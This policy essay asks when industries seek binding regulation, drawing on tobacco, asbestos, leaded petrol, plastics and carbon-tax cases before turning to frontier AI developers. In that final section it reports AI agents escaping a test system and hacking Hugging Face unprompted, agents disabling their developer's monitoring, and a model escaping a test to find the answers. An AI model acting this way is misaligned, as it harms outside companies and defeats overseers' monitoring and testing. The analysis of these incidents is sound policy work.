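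These documents suggest that the company wanted respectability and legal protection, much as the Chicago packers had wanted an inspector's stamp. They contain less about harming other cigarette makers.

### The health groups divide

In 2004 major health groups and Philip Morris supported identical bills in the House and Senate. Givel (2005) reports that the health groups wanted the FDA to restrict advertising, require disclosure of health dangers and make tobacco products less harmful. They argued that the bills would "protect kids and save lives". The House rejected the proposal that year, but a later version became law in June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

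According to Glantz and colleagues, the groups and their allies in Congress thought they could not get a law without the company. Other health researchers and campaigners refused to support the bargain. PRWatch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* points to Project Sunrise, a 1996 planning exercise in which the company decided to weaken its opponents by dividing them. The movement did divide, but the campaigners' own disagreements were enough to explain the split.

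The health groups gained a lot from the Act. The FDA could set standards for tobacco products, restrict advertising and order companies to reduce harmful ingredients. Packs would carry large graphic warnings. States regained the power to restrict cigarette marketing, which a 1965 federal law had taken away.

The law's limits reflect Philip Morris's interests. The FDA cannot ban cigarettes, require a prescription for them or reduce their nicotine to zero. States cannot set their own product standards, except for fire safety. The FDA must consider whether a standard is technically achievable and whether it would create a black market. Glantz and his co-authors expected this requirement to lead to years of lawsuits. Tobacco companies and growers also received three non-voting seats on the scientific advisory committee. Three years earlier, a federal judge had found that the industry had used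 a previous government committee to obstruct research.

Congress did try to stop Philip Morris from using regulation to reassure its customers, the most obvious benefit the company stood to gain. The Act forbids manufacturers from telling consumers anything that suggests the FDA endorses a product or that regulation has made it safer. The chief executive of Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, endorsed the bill in a letter but objected there to limits on what a manufacturer could truthfully say.

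A precedent supported the critics. In 1970 health advocates and tobacco companies agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters had been required to answer those advertisements with free anti-smoking messages, which affected the public more than the advertisements did. The messages disappeared too, and the companies advertised elsewhere. But the critics' belief that Congress would have passed a stronger law in 2009, under a new president, is a guess, since nobody tried that alternative.

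### Did the law protect the market leader?

Rival manufacturers objected that the law would lock in Philip Morris's lead. Glantz and colleagues agreed, and argued that even a perfect law would help the company because regulation tends to preserve the existing market.

This was most likely to happen through the rules on new products. A company could keep selling anything that was on the market by 15 February 2007, but most later products needed FDA approval first. In the two-firm example, a third careless firm would earn 9 and reduce the other two firms' earnings from 16 to 9 each. If approval costs the newcomer more than 9, it stays out and the other two keep earning 16 each.

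But the exemption for existing products covered every company's brands, so it also protected Philip Morris's established rivals from newcomers. Their complaint makes most sense if they had hoped to catch up by launching new products or advertising more. The Act also banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate, but not menthol. A law designed only to hurt Philip Morris's rivals would have banned menthol too, because one of them, Lorillard, then owned the leading menthol brand, Newport.

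There is some evidence that advertising restrictions favour large firms. *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* (Mirza, 2019) compared countries that banned tobacco advertising between 2001 and 2017 with countries that did not. Mirza measured concentration as the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many tiny firms. A ban raised this figure by 0.06, or about 13% of the average. But limited restrictions had little or no effect, and the American Act fell well short of a complete ban.

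The American market was already highly concentrated before the Act, so the law cannot have caused Philip Morris's dominance. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* reports that by 2004 the major companies had more than 90% of the market and Altria had over half.

The market also changed so much afterwards that it is hard to isolate any effect of the Act on market shares. *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* describes ten years of mergers, brand sales and expansion into products that do not burn tobacco. It attributes much of the disruption among cigarette brands from 2014 to 2019 to Reynolds American's merger with Lorillard. Reynolds gained Newport, while Imperial acquired Winston, Maverick, Salem and Kool. The approval rule made it harder to launch a new cigarette, but that does not show that Philip Morris took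 customers from its rivals.

### A theory that fits too easily

Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another former government economist, calls the phenomenon "universal". We should be suspicious of these claims because nearly every regulation helps some company and has some moral argument behind it. Anybody who starts with a finished law and looks for both will probably find them.

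One of Yandle's own examples shows the danger of assuming that a company sought a rule because it profited from it. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of public forest to logging. Timber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser, which had forests of its own, made a profit of $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. Yandle counts this as a success for bootleggers and Baptists, but the profit doesn't show that Weyerhaeuser had asked for the restrictions. DuPont is a stronger example because it publicly backed limits on CFCs that environmental groups also wanted.

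A rule that lasted without support from anyone who profited from it would be evidence against the theory. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and extended the ban to longer ones in 1989, although the tobacco companies fought it hard. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act survived a decade of business lobbying to weaken it. A defender of the theory might reply that airlines saved money on cleaning, or that some exporter welcomed an excuse to refuse a bribe. But if such small benefits are enough, no law could count as evidence against the theory.

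The theory would also be weaker if the supposed bootlegger had opposed the rule, or if the rule's details consistently went against the bootlegger's interests. The fairest way to check is to work out who stands to profit before looking at who lobbied. Kennard did this by measuring where firms' competitors were, and her result could have contradicted the theory.

Attempts to repeal a rule also test the theory, since firms that profit from the rule should defend it. According to the 2018 paper, companies that favour less regulation in general often resist particular cuts. The refrigeration manufacturers who sued to restore the limits on HFCs behaved as the theory predicts. The liquor sellers around Sharp County behaved that way in 2008 but not in 2012, and Horpedahl calls their absence in 2012 a puzzle.

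## Industries that resisted, and support that achieved nothing

Most of the firms described so far asked for a binding rule, so they are a poor sample for learning why firms ask. Suppose 80 of 100 industries cause harm the public can see, and one in ten asks for regulation, whether or not its harm is visible. Ten industries will ask, and eight of them will cause visible harm. Someone who studied only those ten might conclude that visible harm prompts the request, although it makes no difference in this example. This error is called *selection bias*. Avoiding it requires checking whether visible harm was any rarer among industries that did not ask.

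Requests that failed are also easy to overlook, because they leave no statute behind.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that does not burn, and manufacturers put it in insulation, cement and brake linings. People who breathe the fibres can develop scarred lungs or cancer, usually decades later. British factory inspectors documented the lung scarring in 1930, and Britain began regulating factory dust the next year.

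American asbestos makers knew of the danger and concealed it. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The next year their companies and several others began paying for animal research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York, on condition that they would own the results and approve any publication. The report the laboratory published in 1951 left out the tumours its director had found in mice.

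Until the 1960s, the makers had almost no reason to ask for a rule. They were not paying for precautions that their rivals avoided, and customers did not see the harm because workers fell ill only after a long delay. The makers still resisted in the early 1970s, although by then doctors had publicised the cancers and the government had begun to limit workplace dust.

Costly substitutes are part of the explanation. The court that overturned most of the EPA's ban in 1991 noted that, by the agency's own figures, the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save at most about 200 lives.

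Liability for past conduct, which none of the six conditions covers, probably mattered more. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn insulation workers, and in 1982 Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy, facing about 16,000 lawsuits. A company in that position could hurt its defense in court by saying its product needs stricter control. Suppose a rule is worth 5 to the company, as in the first section's example, but the company will owe 100 if it loses in court over past injuries. If asking for the rule raises its chance of losing by more than 5 percentage points, it does better to stay quiet.

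Companies facing asbestos claims eventually asked Congress for a law, but it concerned compensation rather than safety. The bill, which stalled in the Senate in 2006, would have replaced the lawsuits with a $140 billion trust fund.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. A penny's worth treated a gallon of petrol. One of the researchers, Thomas Midgley, expected the compound to earn about $36 million a year (Kovarik 2005, *ETHYL*). GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it. In October 1924 workers making it at a Standard plant went violently insane and several died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned its sale.

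At a federal conference in May 1925 the companies argued that they had no alternative to leaded petrol, but Kovarik shows that they knew of several. Midgley himself had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, and other oil companies already sold anti-knock blends. In 1926 a government panel found "no good grounds" for a ban but asked for further research. The government never carried it out, and for the next forty years the industry paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol and health.

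A seller of unleaded petrol could not easily compete on safety either. Type Investigations (2000), in a polemical but detailed history, describes one such brand that was advertised as needing "no dangerous chemicals". In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol. By then 90% of American petrol was leaded.

GM sold its half of Ethyl in 1962. In January 1970 its president, Ed Cole, announced that from 1974 GM would meet pending clean-air laws with catalytic converters, which remove pollutants from exhaust. Lead coats the chemicals inside a converter and stops it working, so GM now needed petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. An interviewee in Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999) calls Cole a major force in persuading the oil industry to produce it. In 1973 the EPA made unleaded petrol compulsory to protect the converters, according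 to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*.

GM's reversal does not fit any of the five motives well. GM needed another industry to change a product that its own cars depended on, and it no longer had any money in lead. It was not trying to bind its rivals or calm its customers.

Ethyl and DuPont, which made lead additives, sued when the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol. They won before a panel of judges in 1974 but lost before the full court in 1976. Type Investigations reports that DuPont asked the EPA in 1982 to rescind all its lead rules. The resulting bad publicity led the agency to speed up the phase-out instead. Between 1978 and 1991, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%.

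DuPont asked for limits on CFCs only four years after trying to end the limits on lead, so its general attitude to regulation cannot explain both positions. A more likely explanation is that DuPont had CFC substitutes to sell, whereas lead was replaced mostly through better refining, from which the additive makers could not profit. The additive makers also had no safety spending of their own that they wanted rivals to match. Until the geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that industry had caused most of the lead in the environment, few people could see the harm.

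### Consumer brands and the plastics treaty

Food and household-goods companies print their names on plastic packaging, so anyone who finds it on a beach can see who sold it. In September 2022 the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, which promotes reuse and recycling, and the conservation group WWF brought such companies together to campaign for a binding United Nations treaty. Their Business Coalition for a Global Plastics Treaty has more than 300 members, including over 70 consumer-goods companies and retailers, according to Packaging World.

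The Business Coalition for Global Plastics Treaty wants every country to adopt common rules on phasing out certain plastics, designing products and making companies pay to collect and recycle what they sell. In the coalition's *Our statement on the INC-5.2 outcome*, Nestlé's representative complains that fragmented regulation increases costs, which is the patchwork motive on a global scale. The statement also says that "voluntary efforts alone will not be enough". A brand that pays for recyclable packaging has a levelling motive too, because its competitors can keep using the cheapest packaging.

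Delegates from 183 countries met in Geneva in August 2025 to finish the plastic pollution treaty, but the session ended on 15 August without agreement (The Eastleigh Voice's *Talks on global plastic pollution treaty end in Geneva without consensus* (2025)). The last draft satisfied neither side, according to Agence Europe's *Resumption of negotiations for a plastic pollution treaty ended in another failure*. Nearly 100 countries wanted a more ambitious text, while plastic-producing countries wanted a guarantee that the treaty would not cover production.

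The negotiators were seeking consensus, so the producing countries could block an agreement without a majority. The Montreal Protocol was easier to agree on because the largest CFC maker expected to sell the replacement, whereas a limit on plastic production would leave petrochemical companies with less to sell.

Talks restarted in 2026 under a new chair, Julio Cordano, who has been meeting the heads of delegations informally. Some people who want a strong agreement say the process excludes them (Eco-Business, *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*). In October, Cordano said a deal was possible in March 2027 (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026).

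Cordano has since written a guide for negotiators that includes wording to exclude plastic production from the treaty, or to exclude only limits on how much is produced. Environmental groups say the guide favours the industry. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on production, while about 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth in production. The head of America's Plastic Makers, a trade group, called the guide a positive procedural step but opposed treaty rules on chemicals. Negotiations resume in Nairobi in March, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*.

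The coalition's statement after Geneva did not list a production limit among the rules it wanted. A treaty without one might therefore still give the coalition's members much of the uniformity they asked for.

### Oil companies and the carbon tax

The consumer brands have asked for the same thing since 2022, but ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, has been less steady. Its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed the tax in January 2009 as an alternative to the incoming Obama administration's planned cap on emissions. In 2013, after the cap had failed in Congress, he said, "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". Unearthed, the journalism arm of Greenpeace UK, reports both statements in its investigation *Inside Exxon's playbook*.

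The company later returned to the idea as a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, along with BP, Shell, Total and ConocoPhillips. The council proposed a carbon fee starting at $40 a ton, with the revenue returned to the public as a dividend. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, endorsed carbon pricing in March 2021, two months after President Biden took office. The institute also asked the government to avoid "regulatory duplication" (Axios' *Top U.S. oil lobbying group officially endorses carbon pricing* (2021)).

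In May 2021 an Unearthed reporter posing as a recruiter recorded Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist, saying that nobody would propose a tax on all Americans and that a carbon tax "is not going to happen". McCoy said that supporting one gave the company an answer when people asked what policies it favored, and he called it "an effective advocacy tool".

Unearthed published the recording on 30 June. Darren Woods, by then chief executive, said ExxonMobil was "deeply apologetic" and that the comments in no way represented its position (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2021)). A spokesman said McCoy had not helped develop the company's policies. In *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing*, Woods repeated that a price on carbon was essential, acknowledged resistance to a tax and said the company was discussing other options. The Climate Leadership Council suspended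 ExxonMobil that August. The company called the suspension "disappointing and counterproductive" (E&E News' *Exxon suspended from climate group after sting tape*).

The recording is weaker evidence than it first appears. McCoy may have been trying to impress a recruiter, and a company can expect a bill to fail without wanting it to. ExxonMobil also plausibly stood to gain from the tax, because it sells natural gas and a carbon tax falls harder on coal than on gas.

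Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, in *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021), counted each time a quarterly filing by ExxonMobil or its lobbyists named a bill. Only 18 of 3,292 entries since 2011 concerned carbon pricing, and none of the American Petroleum Institute's did. The count is partisan, and a company has little reason to lobby on bills with little chance of passing. ExxonMobil did give the council's campaign $1 million in 2018, but it spent $119 million on federal lobbying between 2011 and 2021.

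Tillerson's reversal is the strongest evidence because he backed the tax while a stricter plan looked possible and dropped it once that threat was gone. Like FTX's support for the crypto bill, the endorsement would have cost the company little unless the law passed. On its website, ExxonMobil now recommends limits on the carbon emitted in making each product, which it distinguishes from "an explicit tax".

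### The cases compared

The table compares these cases with the earlier ones and adds some industries that did not ask for a rule. The last condition refers to the rule the firms wanted or, if they wanted none, the rule they faced or could have asked for. The table omits nuclear operators because a regulator already bound them all when they set up their institute.

| Case | Cost of care it cannot shed | Visible harm | Affordable safer way | Rule likely anyway | Compliance can be checked | Rule reaches rivals | Result |
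|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked for or endorsed a rule** | | | | | | | |
| Potteries, 1863 | Absent | Partly | Present | Present | Partly | Partly | Passed |
| Match makers, 1909–12 | Absent | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Present | Passed |
| Coal operators, 1900s | Partly | Present | Partly | Partly | Partly | Present | No national code |
| Large employers, injury compensation, 1910s | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Passed |
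| DuPont, CFCs, 1986–87 | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Passed |
| Refrigeration makers, HFCs, 2026 | Present | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Present | Rule weakened |
| Exporters, bribery, 1990s | Present | Partly | Present | Partly | Partly | Partly | Passed |
| Meatpackers, 1906 | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Passed |
| Toy makers, 2007 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Passed |
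| Produce growers, 2007 | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Present | Passed |
| Car makers, 1965–67 | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Passed |
| Chemical makers, 2009–16 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Present | Partly | Present | Passed |
| Crypto exchanges, 2021–22 | Partly | Partly | Present | Partly | Partly | Partly | Failed |
| Philip Morris, 1999–2009 | Partly | Present | Absent | Partly | Present | Present | Passed |
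| Consumer brands, plastics, since 2022 | Partly | Present | Partly | Partly | Partly | Present | No treaty yet |
| Oil companies, carbon tax, 2009–21 | Absent | Partly | Partly | Present | Present | Partly | Failed |
| **Did not ask** | | | | | | | |
| Ford, car safety, 1956 | Absent | Partly | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Dropped its campaign |
| DuPont, CFCs, 1980 | Partly | Partly | Present | Partly | Present | Absent | Opposed a rule |
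| Car makers, air bags, 1969–83 | Absent | Present | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Opposed a rule |
| Chemical makers, Responsible Care, 1988 | Absent | Present | Partly | Present | Partly | Partly | Adopted a code |
| Asbestos makers | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Opposed a rule |
| Lead-additive makers | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly | Present | Present | Opposed a rule |

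These marks are judgements made with knowledge of how each case turned out, and the cases are few and were not chosen at random. Another reader would mark some of them differently. The counts can suggest an explanation but not test it.

The two groups differ most in whether the firm bore a cost of taking care that it could not avoid. Thirteen of the 16 cases in the first group had such a cost at least partly, compared with one of the six in the second. This condition is not essential, since the potters and the match makers asked for binding rules without bearing such a cost.

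In every case, including those where firms resisted, the harm was at least partly visible and compliance could be at least partly checked, so these conditions do not explain which industries asked for binding rules. They may explain which industries appear in the table, because an industry whose harm nobody noticed would have faced no campaign and left no record for historians.

In all 16 cases where firms asked for or endorsed a rule, some rule was at least somewhat likely, and in 11 it was clearly likely. This supports the view that firms seldom volunteer for regulation while they have a good chance of avoiding it. However, car makers fought air bags for years under an equally strong threat of regulation. Industry support may also have been part of the reason a rule was likely.

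The availability of an affordable, safer alternative is more closely connected with whether the request succeeded. Such an alternative was fully available in nine of the 11 cases where a rule passed, but in only one of the four that have not produced one. Philip Morris is the main exception. It had no safe cigarette to sell, but it got a law that allowed it to keep selling its existing cigarettes.

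## Do the same conditions hold for AI developers?

Like Philip Morris, developers of advanced AI have no fully safe version of their product to sell, yet some of them are asking for binding rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants the American government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has asked for a federal framework of safety requirements. The companies worry that people will use their models to attack computers or make biological weapons. They also worry about *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision and may do harm that nobody asked for.

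### The cost of taking care

Safety precautions can take a developer money or time, or make its model less capable. The best recent figures are about capability. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the effect on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. An open model from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, solved 85.7%, so the precaution moved Moonshot from almost five points ahead of that model to almost five points behind it.

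A test score does not measure lost sales. Few customers buy a model to break into computers, and K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Companies that look for software flaws legitimately may prefer a model that is better at hacking, but we can't tell from a test score how many do. Moonshot could also easily undo this disadvantage by putting the material back when it trains its next model.

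Delay probably hurts AI developers more than it hurt companies in the historical cases. Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, arguing that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, according to a summary by Fudan University. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the whole industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, so the statement was not purely a staff protest.

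Employees may also make it harder for a developer to drop its precautions, because one that did so openly might lose researchers it could not easily replace. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

Anthropic has accepted one burden before its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, and asked governments to require the same of other leading developers. This fits the levelling motive well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called giving this access a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

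Other offers depend on what competitors do. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer saying it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The Staffordshire potters made a similar offer in 1863.

But being careful may have no net cost for Anthropic. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, with two consecutive profitable quarters. If customers choose Claude partly because they trust its maker, Anthropic is like the careful firm in the first section that earned a premium and did better without a mandate. It would then need another reason to want its rivals bound, such as fear of what they might build.

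### Visible harm and who gets the blame

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test system and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But anyone could see that the agents had attacked a real company without being asked, and Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

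California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed one company, OpenAI, and sued it on 16 November. He called the Hugging Face hack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026) and argued that OpenAI's poor security had made it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He asked a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

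OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but a competitor agreed. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. His agreement is more surprising, because he could have told customers that his own models were safer.

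Still, shared blame among experts and executives is different from shared reputation, which depends on how buyers react. Sales of all fresh spinach stopped within days of the 2006 outbreak. The reports on Hugging Face describe lawsuits and inquiries, but no comparable loss of customers for OpenAI or anyone else. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official quoted by ABC News, said people don't tolerate airline crashes "but we do tolerate significant AI failures".

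Lawsuits also give developers a reason to keep quiet, as they gave asbestos makers. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosures. These include its report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If disclosures mainly supply evidence for plaintiffs, developers will disclose less unless the law requires all of them to disclose.

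### Is there a safer way?

Match makers could replace white phosphorus with a known compound, but AI developers have no equivalent. *Alignment*, the work of making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, remains imperfect. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying he believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

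AI developers also have less motive to support a ban than DuPont did, because DuPont had replacements for CFCs to sell and they have no substitute for their most powerful models. A developer that discovered a reliable alignment method might lobby quite differently, particularly if it could license the method to rivals.

Better procedures can also meet the condition, and the record there is more encouraging. Filtering training data reduced one dangerous ability in K3.1 Pro, although the released model still solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as its predecessor. Companies also know how to isolate a test system and check its security. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. If that report is right, ordinary precautions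 could have made the incident less likely without any advance in alignment.

Amodei treats time as the safer method. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. As in coal mining, no single substitute would suffice. The cost of extra time is also harder to estimate, since nobody knows how much delay would be enough.

### State laws and the fight over preemption

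Three states have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

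Anthropic supported all three, as Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He also asked for much stronger rules, under which outside experts would have to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release.

Its earlier record is less consistent. In 2024 California legislators passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. OpenAI opposed it in a letter. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, Anthropic first opposed the bill, then said its "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain of this.

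In 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the freeze and asked for a federal transparency standard. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill. Amodei's request is good evidence of sincerity because the likely alternative that summer was no state rule at all, so he was not trying to head off a harsher one. But the request also demanded little of Anthropic, which was already publishing safety policies voluntarily, as were OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A law would have made less open rivals do so too.

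OpenAI's timing looks more strategic. It published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that this was the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. A bipartisan draft bill was also circulating. If OpenAI expected some federal rule, it had good reason to offer its own version then.

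Money from the AI industry has gone to both sides of the political fight over state AI laws. Leading the Future, a fund started in 2025 with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigns for a single national framework and against state legislators who have written AI safety laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with strong protections.

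The case for preemption is weaker for AI than it was for cars. California and New York set different reporting deadlines, but a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both. One published framework may also satisfy several states. The case will be stronger if states define incidents differently or demand incompatible audits.

A general federal law looks unlikely for now. President Trump opposes one, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said technology had "rendered obsolete" his chamber's earlier proposals, Duball reports. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department, acting without Congress, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A developer that has seen this might prefer a statute with clear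 tests and a right of appeal. Amodei asks in his proposal for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

### Which duties can anyone check?

| Duty | Who could discover a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anyone | The framework may promise very little |
| Report serious incidents | Victims, whistleblowers, outside investigators | An incident inside the company may stay secret |
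| Test a model before release | Evaluators who repeat the test | The model may cheat |
| Slow development | Evaluators inside the company | Developers have no agreed measure of pace |

Hugging Face could notice that somebody had attacked it. But if an agent disables its developer's monitoring, there may be no outside victim to complain, so regulators would depend on the company or an employee to tell them.

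Testing a model is less straightforward than testing a toy, because a model can sometimes find out how it is being graded. Constantin reports that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test system and finding the answers online. Its score on that test would have been a poor measure of its abilities.

Auditors also need something definite to check, which the chemical industry's auditors lacked. If auditors in Illinois only check whether a developer follows a framework it wrote itself, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy. Amodei has called for high safety standards enforced by an agency like the one that certifies aircraft. Such standards would avoid this weakness if someone could write them.

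Slowing down is the hardest duty to verify. A developer could report a pause in its main training run while continuing to improve its models in other ways. Amodei therefore makes embedded evaluators the first step of his plan and compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They could see far more than a visiting auditor, but they would still depend on the company to show them everything, and after some years they might sympathise with it.

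### Chinese models

The sixth condition, that the rule should reach all serious rivals, is the most doubtful for AI. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro still trails the best closed models at hacking, but American developers can no longer assume that foreign rivals are too weak to matter.

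American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

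A wider ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers could stop a shipment of white phosphorus matches, but people can download a model from abroad, and its developer can't recall it. The government has more power over the American companies that host or use the model. It could require them to choose only tested models, as Wal-Mart required tests from its toy suppliers. That would protect American developers' sales at home, but not in other countries.

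A rule on American developers alone could benefit Chinese ones, as a domestic rule benefited the foreign firm in the first section's example. In January 2026, Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped. By September he wanted democratic countries to slow down first while they sought agreements with China, starting with narrow bans on uses such as making biological weapons. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, which is plausible only while American developers are ahead.

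Moonshot's removal of hacking material is some evidence that Chinese developers will take precautions without an American law. But DeepSeek's higher score on the same test suggests that Moonshot's precaution did not constrain even its Chinese competitors.

### From voluntary promises to the White House Accord

The first joint commitments were voluntary. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release and share information about risks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, later required companies to publish frameworks, so those that had kept their promises had little new to do.

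National policy has stayed voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review progress. President Trump also planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was "a start".

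Under deadlines since added to the accord, the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The administration has also considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

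Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care, the accord could lead to better practice or delay a law. Delay is a worry because the accord includes most of the leading American developers, and Malhotra and colleagues found that wide participation does most to weaken support for regulation. But the signatories can no longer easily argue that outside audits are impractical.

Promises can also gain some legal force indirectly. California alleges that OpenAI's statements about safety and security were deceptive. A developer that ignores its own public commitment therefore risks a similar claim, even though the commitment itself has no penalty. This risk may encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones.

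### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Even if every leading developer sincerely wants to slow down as long as the others do, a private contract to do so might be illegal, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer. A joint limit can raise every firm's profits even if none of them spends anything on safety, so a court looking only at the agreement might not be able to tell a safety pact from a cartel.

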